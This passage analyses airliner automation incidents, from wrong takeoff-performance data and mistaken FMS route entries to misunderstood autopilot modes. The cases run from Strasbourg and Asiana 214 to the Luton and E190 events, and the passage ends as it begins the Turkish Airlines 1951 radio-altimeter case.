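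The written procedures did not require the crew to compare all three sources. One step required pilots to check that the total on the CDU agreed with the flight papers, but the final loadsheet listed the takeoff weight instead. LATAM told ANSV that pilots compare the weight in the tablet with the one on the CDU, but ANSV did not find this check in the manuals it examined. These two weights also differ by the taxi fuel, so a pilot has to judge whether they are close enough.

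### Other takeoffs with wrong figures

An Air France 777 freighter had taken off with almost the same error at Paris Charles de Gaulle on 22 May 2015. FlightGlobal, a trade news service, dates it to 2019 in a comment on the Milan accident, but that is the year BEA's *Serious incident on 22 May 2015 at Paris* (2019) appeared in English. The crew used a weight of 243 tonnes instead of 343. According to FlightGlobal, they calculated a rotation speed of 152 knots but needed 175 and a larger flap setting. The tail protection used all its authority to hold the nose at 9 degrees, and the crew selected full thrust.

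The freighter crossed the far end of the runway at about 170 feet. According to the summary in BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777-F registered F-GUOC*, the crew worked out during the climb that they had made a 100-tonne mistake. In findings that ANSV reproduces, the BEA said that simply speaking a figure aloud can undermine a double calculation meant to be independent. It also criticised the lack of any check that covered the loadsheet, the tablets and the FMS together. Investigators had described the weakness more than five years before it affected the LATAM crew.

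At Melbourne on 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340-500 with 275 people on board struck its tail and overran the runway. IEEE Spectrum's *Typo Officially Confirmed To Have Caused Airliner Tail-Strike on Takeoff* describes a wrong weight typed into a laptop. The weight was again wrong by 100 tonnes. Australian Aviation reports that, according to the Australian investigators, the error was not detected in the later checks. This was an entry error, although the pilot made it in a separate computer, not the FMS.

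An error can also begin at the CDU. FlightGlobal's *Speed-data entry error preceded 747-400F's undetected tail-strike* reports that the captain of an Air Atlanta Icelandic freighter entered an incorrect rotation speed into the FMS before taking off from Frankfurt Hahn. Comparing two calculations of the takeoff speeds cannot catch a mistake made after the calculation, so somebody has to compare the speeds in the CDU with their source.

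*Boeing 737-8, G-CRUX* (2026), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a 737 MAX take-off from London Luton on 22 April 2025 that was almost the reverse of the Milan case. The crew prepared to use the full runway but then agreed to start from an intersection, which left them 1,771 metres instead of 2,116. They had checked the performance figures for the shorter distance and believed that they had updated the FMS, but the recorded data showed that V2 had not changed since the original entry. The engines reached 82.1 per cent thrust, when the shorter runway required 85.2 and the full length 81.4.

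The aircraft left the ground 162 metres before the end of the paved runway and crossed the end at 13 feet. The difference in thrust was only about three percentage points, far smaller than the weight errors, but the runway was much shorter than Milan's 3,914 metres. The AAIB warned that if an engine had failed, the crew might have been unable either to stop on the runway or to clear obstacles. At Milan the wrong weight was in the tablets and the FMS was correct, whereas at Luton the crew had checked the new departure point on the tablet but the FMS still held the old data.

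On 13 June 2025, an Airbus A320 also took off from an intersection at Luton with figures for the full runway. AAIB (2026) reported that the crew noticed nothing during the takeoff, and the airline found the error later that day in its recorded flight data.

| Flight | What was wrong | Where the error began |
|---|---|---|
| A340-500, Melbourne, 2009 | Takeoff weight 100 tonnes too low | Entering the weight into a laptop |
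| 777 freighter, Paris, 2015 | Takeoff weight 100 tonnes too low | Working out the weight |
| 777-300ER, Milan, 2024 | Takeoff weight 100 tonnes too low | Working out the weight |
| 747-400 freighter, Frankfurt Hahn | Rotation speed | Entering the speed into the FMS |
| 737 MAX, Luton, 2025 | Thrust and V2 for a longer runway | Leaving the old values in the FMS |

None of these takeoffs killed anyone, partly because the runways were long and the pilots added thrust in time. ANSV counts at least 31 serious incidents and accidents caused by wrong takeoff parameters between 1999 and 2015, three of them fatal.

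### Wrong routes

Takeoff figures are particularly hard to check because a wrong speed looks like any other speed. A wrong route can be easier to see because the map display draws it, but the crew still have to look at the map before they activate the route.

In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, from the north at night. According to AIN's *The Problem with Automation*, the controller cleared the crew to fly an arrival route called ROZO 1, and the captain asked to fly directly to the Rozo radio beacon instead. The controller refused and repeated the original clearance, but the crew misunderstood him.

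While the aircraft was still descending, the pilots selected "R", the code for Rozo, in the FMS. This called up a different beacon with the same code, and the aircraft turned 90 degrees left, towards mountains. The ground proximity warning sounded as the aircraft descended through 9,000 feet. The crew tried to climb, but the aircraft hit a mountainside, killing 159 people. Four survived with severe injuries.

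The crew made two errors before the turn. They first misunderstood the clearance, which in the five-step scheme is an error in working out a value, and then selected the wrong beacon. Flying to the real Rozo beacon would still have departed from the clearance, but the second error caused the large turn. AIN says that checking the navigation display, which would have shown the turn, might have prevented the accident. The FMS could confirm that "R" was a beacon in its database, but could not determine which beacon the pilots meant.

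The origin of the error is less clear in an Australian incident. On 19 November 2025, a Regional Express Saab 340 took off from Townsville with 18 people on board. When the first officer engaged the autopilot to follow the programmed departure route, the aircraft immediately rolled left, away from that route. The captain disengaged the autopilot, flew by hand and asked the controller for headings.

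ATSB's *Saab 340's deviation from planned SID flight path* (2026) reports that the captain had probably programmed the departure before starting the engines, while the aircraft was using external power. The points along the departure later appeared in the FMS as invalid data, so the FMS turned the aircraft towards the first point that was still active, at the far end of the departure. The investigators could not determine why the data was invalid.

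There is no evidence that a pilot typed the route wrongly. The airline did not require crews to check the programmed route again after engine start, and the ATSB found that this increased the risk of leaving with a data error. The missing check could explain why an error persisted, but not how it arose. The change of power supply is an obvious possible cause, since the finding concerns routes entered on external power, but the investigators did not establish a link. The incident could therefore be either an entry error or an execution error in the five-step scheme, and it should not count as evidence for either.

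The airline wanted pilots to check the first point after takeoff, but the captain thought this meant the first point of the company's flight plan. The ATSB could not tell whether this misunderstanding contributed.

### Right entry, wrong flaps

ATSB's *Incorrect configuration occurrences involving Embraer E190s, VH-A2T and VH-A2V* (2025) describes two landings by Alliance Airlines, an Australian carrier, in which the FMS held the planned setting but the crew did not follow it. The flights were to Olympic Dam on 4 February 2025 and The Granites on 8 March 2025. Both crews decided before descending to land with full flap, the first because of wind and the second to shorten the landing. They entered full flap and the matching speeds into the FMS, and each time one pilot checked the other's entries.

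About 25 minutes later, both crews instead set flap 5, the usual setting, which one of the captains said crews used around 90 per cent of the time. One of the first officers had used full flap only in training.

Landing with less flap requires a higher speed. At the first aircraft's weight, the reference speed over the runway threshold was 123 knots with full flap and 131 with flap 5. The crew had planned to fly the approach at 128 knots, which was below the reference speed for the flaps they actually set. The second crew planned 120 knots, but the reference speed for their flap setting was 123. The ATSB judged that both aircraft still had enough margin to land safely.

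The pilots on the first flight noticed that the nose seemed high, the aircraft sank during the landing and the captain sometimes had to override the autothrottle, but they blamed the hot, turbulent air. The captain realised what had happened only after landing. The second crew noticed nothing, and the airline found the error in its flight data.

The ATSB explains both cases as memory lapses. It is hard to remember to do something unusual later without a well-timed reminder, and people under high workload tend to do what they usually do. The before-landing checklist required the crew to check that the flaps were set, but not that the setting matched the plan.

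Most of Alliance's E190s had newer software that displayed a message when the flaps differed from the setting in the FMS, and normally adjusted the approach speed to suit the actual flaps. The two aircraft in these incidents had older software, in which the autothrottle held the speed the pilots had typed, regardless of the flap setting. Both crews rarely or never flew that version. Alliance has since added a check of the planned flap setting to the checklist, and now requires the pilot flying to have the relevant FMS page open before the approach.

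The E190 cases show the limits of remedies that concentrate on accurate data entry. The crews entered the right values and their cross-checks worked, but a later action still contradicted the plan.

### Making the checks independent

After the Milan accident, LATAM forbade pilots to ask each other for the figures used in performance calculations. Each pilot must now take them directly from the official document. The airline also added a third iPad so that the relief pilot can join the check.

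The ban directly addresses how the Milan error spread. It would not protect a crew whose loadsheet was wrong, because both pilots would copy the same wrong weight from it. Comparing the weight with the FMS would not help either if the FMS zero fuel weight came from that loadsheet. To catch such an error, the crew would need either a rough idea of what the aircraft should weigh or equipment that weighs it.

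Pilots' sense of normal figures is also weakening. The BEA cites increasing use of performance software as one reason the Air France crew did not apply any sense of scale. When the software chooses a different combination of flap, thrust and speeds for each departure, pilots have fewer stable numbers to remember. The LATAM instructor also flew the 787, and his two colleagues were fairly new to the 777.

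Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warned in *Take-off Performance* (2026) that wrong data may be "flown by the automation as though it were correct". If a change after taxiing begins leaves the aircraft with less runway, the CAA wants crews to stop, repeat the whole calculation, enter the new values and have both pilots confirm them. It tells crews not to adjust the old figures mentally, and to refuse a change if they need to.

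The instruction to confirm the entry as well as the calculation is sensible and addresses the Luton error directly, but it requires more careful work from crews who are short of time. Awareness campaigns have had limited reach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its revised bulletin on wrong takeoff parameters in September 2021, but none of the three LATAM captains recalled their 777 training emphasising the risk.

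Airlines can find errors after a flight by searching its recorded data for slow acceleration, a long takeoff roll or a low height at the end of the runway. These searches can reveal mistakes that crews never noticed, as happened with the A320 at Luton. LATAM began monitoring the height at the runway's end only after the Milan event.

### Plausibility checks and nuisance warnings

According to iTnews, the ATSB had already asked manufacturers in its 2011 study of takeoff errors to add "reasonability checks" where possible, and software that warns the crew when two computers disagree. The investigators had found programs that accepted unrealistically low or mismatched values, and some that opened with the previous flight's data still in place. Boeing warned that such changes could be ineffective or produce more nuisance warnings.

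Boeing's objection has merit for simple checks. A program that checked only whether a weight was possible for the aircraft would have accepted 228.8 tonnes, because a 777-300ER with the same load could weigh that at the start of a short flight. The figure was clearly wrong only when compared with the fuel on board. Limits tight enough to catch it would have produced false warnings on ordinary departures.

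Suppose one takeoff in 100,000 uses wrong data, the same invented rate as before. If a check catches every such case but also gives a false warning on one takeoff in 1,000, crews will see about 100 false warnings for each real one and will learn to dismiss the warnings.

A comparison between the tablet and the FMS should do much better. On the LATAM flight, the planned and final zero fuel weights differed by about 2.5 tonnes, and the total weights with and without taxi fuel differed by about half a tonne. Neither difference would have triggered a warning set at ten tonnes, but a 100-tonne error would have. The practical obstacle is that tablets like LATAM's are not connected to the aircraft. The comparison would also miss a wrong weight that was in both devices.

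The Milan message, "V-speeds unavailable", was a kind of plausibility warning. It failed because it gave only the symptom, that the FMS could not calculate the speeds, and not the cause, that the weight and thrust setting in the FMS were incompatible. In the 737 simulator study, a display that signalled a fault by removing a symbol had a similar weakness. Rewording the message would cost less than new equipment, and changing the manual would cost less still. ANSV criticised both the message and the manual but did not formally recommend changing either.

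### Monitoring the takeoff

EASA opened a rulemaking project on takeoff errors in 2023 and published a proposal, NPA 2025-01, in 2025. ANSV summarises its three functions. A takeoff performance monitoring system would:

1. check the entered takeoff parameters and warn of errors;
2. check the aircraft's position and direction when the takeoff begins;
3. on large transport aircraft only, compare actual with required performance during the takeoff itself.

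The first function should catch errors like those at Milan and Frankfurt Hahn before the aircraft moves. The second is suited to the Luton errors, where the figures were valid for a takeoff from farther back on the runway. Neither would catch the wrong beacon at Cali or the forgotten flap setting on the E190s.

The third function has the most general appeal because it measures what the aircraft is doing. Ignoring drag and friction, acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, so with the same thrust an aircraft weighing 328.4 tonnes accelerates at about 70 per cent of the rate of one weighing 228.8 tonnes. The difference is present from the first seconds, when the aircraft can still stop easily.

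However, at Milan the FMS had the correct weight and the reduced thrust setting, so a monitor that only predicted acceleration from those two values would not have detected a problem. The monitor would also have to calculate whether the aircraft could reach a safe speed in the runway remaining. A false alarm during the takeoff roll is more serious than one at the gate, since it could make a crew abandon a safe takeoff at high speed.

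Onboard equipment that weighs the aircraft would add a value that no pilot had typed or calculated, and could reveal even a wrong loadsheet. ANSV lists the lack of such equipment, and of takeoff monitoring, among the factors that contributed to the accident.

EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-01, would apply to new aircraft designs and, six years after the amended regulation takes effect, to new aircraft of existing designs. The later date would be about 2033 if EASA completes its work in 2027. NPA 2025-01 was still a proposal when ANSV reported in February 2026. In July, the CAA still described automated alerting systems as under development, although EASA considers the technology mature and some systems are already certified.

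Airlines would not have to fit the equipment to aircraft already in service. EASA cited the cost and complexity of the work and the variety of existing avionics. Manufacturers including Airbus and Boeing agreed that a general requirement would not be worth its cost. Airbus offers the equipment as an option for some existing types.

ANSV calls the proposal a significant step but objects that it leaves out the aircraft most exposed to the risk. The ages of the aircraft in these cases support the objection. The LATAM 777 dates from 2012 and the two E190s from 2008 and 2009. An airliner built in 2032, just before the expected deadline, would still be flying in 2049, with no monitor required, if it reached the age of the older E190.

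The cost argument is harder to judge without an estimate of how many accidents a retrofit would prevent. It is also weaker for aircraft types on which the manufacturer already sells the system as an option, because the manufacturer has solved much of the engineering problem. A requirement limited to those types would cover part of the existing fleet without asking every manufacturer to redesign old avionics. ANSV agreed with the earlier recommendations from other investigators and noted that EASA had already considered and rejected a general retrofit, but it issued no recommendation of its own.

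## Investigations of wrong or misunderstood modes

At Milan, the equipment worked properly but used a wrong figure. In a mode accident, the crew's figure or intention is correct, but the active mode gives it a different meaning. Recorders cannot show which mode a pilot had in mind, so investigators can be more certain of their account when the pilots survive to explain it.

### Strasbourg: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

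On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in cloud hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes in unusual detail the controls the crew used.

The crew had planned an approach with a glideslope to guide the descent. When the controller warned of a delay, they agreed to approach from the other direction, which had no glideslope, so they had to set the descent themselves. The captain briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, according to the FAA's accident history, *Airbus A320-111*.

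An A320 pilot can set a descent as an angle or a vertical speed. Both modes share one knob and one window on the right of the flight control unit, and a button in the middle of the unit switches between them. Sarter and Woods describe this kind of window in their example of a 2.5-degree descent that becomes 2,500 feet per minute.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the digits 3 and 3 | 3.3 degrees down | 3,300 feet per minute down |
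| Window in 1992 | -3.3 | -33 |
| Window after the later change | -3.3 | -3300 |
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degree | 100 feet per minute |

RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal descent rate as about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. It hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, about 45 seconds after leaving 5,000 feet. It would normally have been at 4,300 feet at that point.

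Both pilots died, so nobody could ask them what they had meant to do. The investigators thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the panel had failed. The first finding could mean that the crew forgot to press the button, pressed it ineffectively, or dialled in the briefed digits mechanically. The first two are errors in choosing the mode, and the third is closer to an entry error. The Commission of Investigation wrote in its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* that confusion between the two modes "appeared probable". A mix-up of 3.3 and 33 is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is not an established fact.

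The crew had several cues but very little time to use them. The window showed the wrong kind of number from the start. The main display showed the active mode and put a box around its label for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot can read those letters only by looking within about two degrees of them. The speed began to rise, and 28 seconds before impact the captain extended the airbrakes without asking why it was rising. About 15 seconds before impact, he remarked that they needed to watch the descent. French rules did not require a ground proximity warning system, and Air Inter had not fitted one.

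Until then, the pilots had talked only about the lateral path and the aircraft's configuration. The Commission of Investigation concluded that they had almost completely stopped checking the vertical path, probably because they trusted the autopilot to do what they thought they had asked. It also blamed an imbalance in the displays, which showed the aircraft's position over the ground at a glance on a map but had nothing comparable for its height along the approach.

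The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The Commission of Investigation noted that neither had flown a new-generation aircraft before. No earlier airliner had an angle mode, and Air Inter's crews seldom flew approaches that called for it.

The investigators criticized the window for showing digits three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. They also objected that Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main display, which did not show the selected vertical speed or angle. They found at least two very similar incidents in other countries, unknown to the manufacturers, the certification authorities and other airlines. At least one airline had forbidden its crews to use the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

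The later change to the window added two zeros to a vertical speed. This is a good remedy because a pilot who expects -3.3 can notice two extra digits at first glance much more easily than a missing decimal point.

### San Francisco: an autothrottle that stayed on

Level change mode on the Boeing 737 is called flight level change on the Boeing 777 and the Embraer E190. Because this mode controls speed with pitch, a pilot who flies the pitch by hand to reach a particular path may leave no automation controlling the speed.

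On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, in 2014. Unlike the pilots in the Strasbourg accident, the Asiana pilots survived, so investigators could interview them.

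The approach was visual and began slightly high. As SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* relates, the crew accepted an instruction to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and then mismanaged the descent. What followed depended on two rules of the automation:

1. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected flight level change. The panel held 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned approach, and the aircraft was already below it. The automation therefore began a climb.
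2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Overriding the levers in this mode put the autothrottle into hold, in which it leaves them wherever the pilot puts them.
4. He lowered the nose to get down to the correct path. He believed that the autothrottle would still look after the speed, but it no longer did.

The crew had already fallen behind in managing the flight, but their first wrong instruction to the automation was selecting flight level change, an error in choosing the mode under the five-step scheme. The altitude set on the panel was correct for its purpose, but in this mode it caused a climb when the crew wanted to descend.

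None of the three pilots in the Asiana cockpit noticed when the mode annunciation changed to HOLD. The autothrottle was still engaged, although the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) describes the pilots as having shut it off. This was deceptive because a disconnected autothrottle would at least have made it clear who was responsible for the thrust.

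At 500 feet, the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Flight Safety Foundation describes these as signs of an unstable approach, and Asiana's rules required crews to abandon an approach that was unstable at that height. A glance at the path or the speed would have reassured a pilot, because the aircraft was close to the correct path and had just slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots. The crew recognised at about 200 feet that the speed was low, but they did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so.

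Speed also fell with the thrust levers at idle before Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, but a faulty instrument started that sequence.

In its probable cause, the NTSB cited only the crew's errors: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately, and abandoned the approach too late. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately. The NTSB said this "increased the likelihood of mode error", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Asiana Accident at San Francisco 6 July 2013*.

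The 777 also had a function that turns a disconnected autothrottle back on when the aircraft gets too slow, but it did not work in hold mode. The investigators found that if the function had been available on this approach, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident. This makes the design more important than its place among the contributing factors suggests.

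The NTSB addressed 15 of its 27 recommendations to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing.

### Alice Springs: a higher altitude that cancelled the level-off

On 24 August 2023, an Alliance Airlines E190 was descending towards Alice Springs in good weather with 67 people on board. The crew expected to fly over the airport and circle. When the aircraft was at 6,600 feet, about 12 nautical miles out, the controller offered them a direct approach instead, and they accepted.

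ATSB's *Flight management occurrence involving Embraer E190, VH-UYN* (2024) describes a crew who thought they were too high. They extended the slats, flaps and speedbrakes, selected flight level change, and lowered the landing gear. With no extra thrust to balance the added drag, the autopilot lowered the nose to hold 200 knots, and the rate of descent nearly doubled in eight seconds.

| Time | What happened | Active vertical mode | Descent (feet per minute) | Feet above the ground |
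|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:22:46 | Crew lowered the landing gear | Flight level change | 1,604 | Not recorded |
| 16:22:54 | Gear locked down, and the mode changed | Flight path angle | 3,056 | 2,290 |
| 16:22:57 | Autopilot began to capture 3,300 feet | Altitude select | 3,346 | 2,100 |
| 16:23:00 | Pilot flying dialled in a higher altitude | Altitude select | 3,075 | 1,843 |
| 16:23:01 | Capture cancelled | Flight path angle | 3,000 | 1,809 |
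| 16:23:09 | Pilot flying raised the altitude again | Flight path angle | 2,945 | 1,541 |
| 16:23:12 | Pilot flying disconnected the autopilot | None | 2,973 | 1,498 |

The crew's first error, before anyone pressed a wrong button, was to add drag in a mode that responds by lowering the nose. The pilot flying recalled that the aircraft pitched down more than expected. The ATSB considered the extra drag unnecessary because the aircraft had enough distance left to descend normally.

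The ATSB concluded that the pilot flying had inadvertently changed the mode to flight path angle at 16:22:54, either by pressing the button for that mode or by deselecting flight level change, which has the same effect. Neither pilot remembered doing either, but the recorder showed none of the messages that a fault would have produced.

An E190 pilot selected a higher altitude to stop descending, but changing the selected altitude during a capture cancels the capture on that aircraft. The autopilot returned to flight path angle mode and, because no angle had been set, held the current one, about 13 degrees down. A 737 pilot can make nearly the same mistake during altitude acquire.

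If the pilot flying had not changed the altitude setting, the autopilot would probably have levelled off at the crew's target of 3,300 feet, only about 150 feet above the top of a nearby ridge. The aircraft descended no lower than 3,316 feet, so the change did not take it below that target. But the change removed the automation's only instruction to stop descending, and at 16:23:12 the aircraft was about half a minute from the ground.

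When a pilot selects a new mode, it flashes on the main display for three seconds against a green background. The pilot flying thought he had probably seen the changes without taking them in, as some of the pilots in the 747 simulator seem to have done. The captain was looking out at the ridge, which was reasonable on a visual approach over high ground.

The rate of descent was a better cue because pilots can read it without understanding any mode. The airline's limit at that height was 2,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft had exceeded 3,000 by the time the mode changed. The pilot flying noticed the problem quite quickly, reacting six seconds later, but then lost 12 seconds because the obvious correction did not work. After he disconnected the autopilot, the thrust did not rise for another eight seconds because the autothrottle was still on and the speed was above its target.

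### Honiara: a speed knob left in manual

Six months later, on 23 February 2024, another Alliance E190 lost speed after taking off from Honiara in the Solomon Islands with 70 people on board. ATSB's *Incorrect configuration involving Embraer E190, VH-UYI* (2025) traces the loss of speed to a missed turn of a knob.

The E190's speed knob has two positions. In the FMS position, the FMS sets the target speed and the display shows it in magenta. In the manual position, the pilot sets the target and the display shows it in cyan. The captain meant to take off with the knob in the FMS position, but it stayed in manual with a target of 80 knots, far too slow for the aircraft to fly.

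The takeoff itself was normal because takeoff mode does not use this speed target. Once the aircraft left the ground, its logic raised the target from 80 to 125 knots. At 1,200 feet, flight level change engaged, and the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft from about 144 knots toward 125. The speed fell over the next 20 seconds.

The captain, who was monitoring, was watching the weather and traffic and making a radio call. He then felt that the aircraft was "draggy", saw 134 knots, and retracted one stage of flap to reduce drag. This was a mistake because the minimum speed for that step was 154 knots. Retracting the flap raised the top of the amber low-speed band on the display from about 125 knots to 135, so the aircraft, which had been slow but safe, was now inside the band.

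The first officer noticed the low-speed markings and reached for the speed knob to switch it to manual and dial in a higher speed, but found it already in manual. He turned it to FMS 21 seconds after the flap change. The aircraft accelerated to 190 knots, and the stall warning never went off.

The autothrottle's low-speed protection does not work in flight level change mode. But the E190 had a partial safeguard that the 777 lacked in hold mode. Its logic would not leave the target speed inside the amber band, and it raised the target to 131 knots during the turn.

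In the five-step scheme, the error is in choosing the mode, because the FMS held the right speed but the knob kept the automation from using it. Unlike the Strasbourg crew, these pilots had plenty of time to notice the problem. The cyan 80 was on the display before the engines started, and the aircraft took off about half an hour after it left the gate. But the first officer said nobody had specifically told him to check the colour. The captain had spent the time before departure dealing with a wrong loadsheet, an unsuitable flight plan and a failed radio, and reported that he was mentally tired.

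The knob was in manual because Alliance's procedures had pilots set it there during the pre-flight checks. They were supposed to switch it to FMS shortly before starting the engines, so a single lapse left it in the wrong mode. Alliance believed that setting the knob to manual cleared old speeds from the FMS, but the avionics manufacturer told the ATSB that the FMS clears them itself two minutes after landing. Alliance had taken the step from one of Embraer's two manuals. The other, which Embraer used in its own training, left it out. Embraer has since deleted the step, according to the ATSB, and Alliance's pilots now set the knob to FMS from the start.

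### Nagoya: the pilot against the go-around mode

In the other cases, the automation did something the crew had not intended, and they did not oppose it for long. At Nagoya on 26 April 1994, however, a pilot and the autopilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 worked against each other until the aircraft was out of control. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. This selected the mode for abandoning a landing, which adds thrust and raises the nose. He pushed the control column forward to get back to the approach path, and the crew engaged the autopilots while go-around mode was still active. The first officer held the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, nose-down. The autopilot responded by moving the whole horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface they are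 attached to, nose-up, opposing his input.

Disconnecting the autopilot left the stabiliser where it was. When the thrust later increased, the pilots could no longer keep the nose down. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and crashed beside the runway.

The first error was selecting a mode by accident. The annunciations showed go-around mode, and the captain noticed, since he told the first officer about it. But the crew did not know how to leave the mode correctly and had no clear sign of what the stabiliser was doing. The force needed on the column was a cue, but a pilot who thinks he is only correcting a high approach may push harder. This was a mode error in the strict sense, because pushing is the correct action when the autopilot is off.

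Three years earlier, the crew of an Interflug A310 had the same kind of struggle over Moscow after a controller told them to abandon their landing. The aircraft stalled four times before they regained control, but nobody was hurt.

In the Nagoya accident, Japan's investigators judged that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the modes or the effect of overriding the autopilot, and that nothing directly warned them about the stabiliser. Airbus had already offered a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard against it in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

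### Blaming the crew or the design

Investigators officially avoid assigning blame, and NTSB members do not use terms like "pilot error" (Kim, Melendez and colleagues, 2014, *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*). But they must choose which findings are causes and which are contributing factors, and readers understandably take that choice as a judgment of blame.

The case against the crews is strong because each had a cue that required no special knowledge of modes. The Strasbourg crew could have read their vertical speed, and the Asiana crew could have felt or seen that the thrust levers were at idle. Manufacturers also tell pilots to disconnect the automation and fly by hand if the aircraft does not do what they expect. The Alice Springs crew did so and recovered. This rule protects pilots even from design flaws that no one has found yet, whereas changing a display fixes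 only the flaw it was meant to fix.

The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, however, because pilots often take over from only part of the automation. At San Francisco, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and then pulled back the thrust levers, which put the autothrottle into hold. At Alice Springs, the autothrottle remained engaged and delayed the thrust. At Nagoya, disconnecting the autopilot left the stabiliser where the autopilot had moved it. Advice to fly by hand should therefore also specify what to do about thrust and trim.

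Those who blame the design argue that such lapses are predictable. The French Commission of Investigation acknowledged the Strasbourg crew's poor cross-checking, but could not rule out similar lapses in other crews "whatever the level of training may be". However, a study of the layout earlier in the same investigation could not establish that the layout alone had caused the Strasbourg crew's error.

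The Commission of Investigation also questioned how authorities had certified the A320. They had relied mostly on the first impressions of test pilots, who know an aircraft better than its future users do and make different mistakes. They had also treated a wrong descent target caused by a panel fault as easy for the crew to detect and correct, so they classed the consequences above 400 feet as minor. The investigators replied that detection is a matter of probability too. If a wrong target occurs at a rate *e* per flight hour, and crews fail to catch it in time with probability *m*, the rate of accidents is

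*e* × *m*.

Treating the fault as detectable assumes that crews never miss it (*m* = 0). The fault had appeared in service about once in a million flight hours. If crews missed one in 100 of these, an invented figure, and every miss ended in a crash, there would be one accident in 100 million hours, ten times the certification limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. The same formula applies to pilots' own mode errors, which are likely to be far more frequent than panel faults.

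In the formula, better design can reduce *e*, as the extra zeros did at Strasbourg, and better displays can reduce *m*. Training and cross-checking mainly reduce *m*. The dispute over the true cause is therefore partly about which factor somebody could have reduced at the least cost. Woods and Sarter propose a third reading, that these events are breakdowns of coordination between the operators and the automation. This describes San Francisco and Nagoya better than either simple verdict does, but an airline or manufacturer still has to decide what to change.

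After the Asiana investigation, Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, put responsibility on both the crew and the designers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes his criticism of the crew for relying on systems "without fully understanding how they interacted". In a press release that A Life Aloft (2014) reproduces, he also said good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties". The two statements are consistent, but they do not help much in deciding who is responsible in a particular case.

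Design changes can also create new errors. The Nagoya modification gives a pilot's push priority over the autopilot, which would probably have saved that aircraft. But if pressure on the controls can override the autopilot, pilots can also do it by accident. According to the FAA history, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, inadvertently disconnected the autopilot in 1972 while trying to fix a landing gear problem. They did not notice the aircraft descending slowly into the Everglades. If designers let pilots override the automation, they also have to make the result obvious.

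The most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings is how often other competent crews make the same mistake. After Honiara, Alliance searched its recorded data from January 2022 to July 2024 and found 254 flights in which crews had used the manual speed setting. In 112 of them, the crews had not set a speed. On 76 of those flights, crews turned the knob to FMS during the takeoff run, when they should have been watching the runway and the instruments. The last 50 events involved 38 different captains, so one captain's tiredness is hardly an adequate explanation.

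Not all 36 aircraft in the count necessarily lost speed. Some of their crews may have followed the rules exactly, because Alliance's procedures required crews who found the wrong setting to correct it after passing 400 feet. The crews may still bear some responsibility, since Embraer knew of no similar events at other airlines. The ATSB considered it likely that Alliance's training had a weakness. Another E190 airline that the ATSB examined left the knob in FMS throughout, so its crews did not have to remember to change the setting.

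The two Alliance events involved the same aircraft type, but only the Honiara investigation had a count of other crews' errors, and the ATSB's public summaries differ accordingly. The ATSB headlined its Honiara summary *Unnecessary step in standard operating procedures leads to incorrect mode selection* (2025). For Alice Springs, *E190 airliner's high rate of descent* (2024) emphasised the crew's attention to modes, and FlightGlobal attributed the event to their "mode confusion".

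A similar search could test the verdict on Alice Springs. The recorders store the selected altitude and the active mode, so Alliance could count how often crews cancel a capture by changing the selected altitude, and measure how long they take to notice. If this happens regularly, Embraer would have good reason to change the logic or add a warning, but if few other crews have done it, more training on that rule would be a reasonable response.

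## Investigations of errors in the machine's own execution

In the mode accidents, the automation had correct data and followed its rules. In another group of events, the crew's settings were acceptable, but the automation acted on false data or faulty logic. Under the five-step scheme, these are errors in the machine's execution. Pilots still have to catch them, so investigations of these faults usually examine the crew's monitoring as well.

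### Amsterdam: a height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying the aircraft on his 17th training flight with passengers. The captain was instructing him, and a third pilot was observing.

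The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's return from the ground. The right one worked and supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot in use. The left one showed −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had registered a fault, which it did not.

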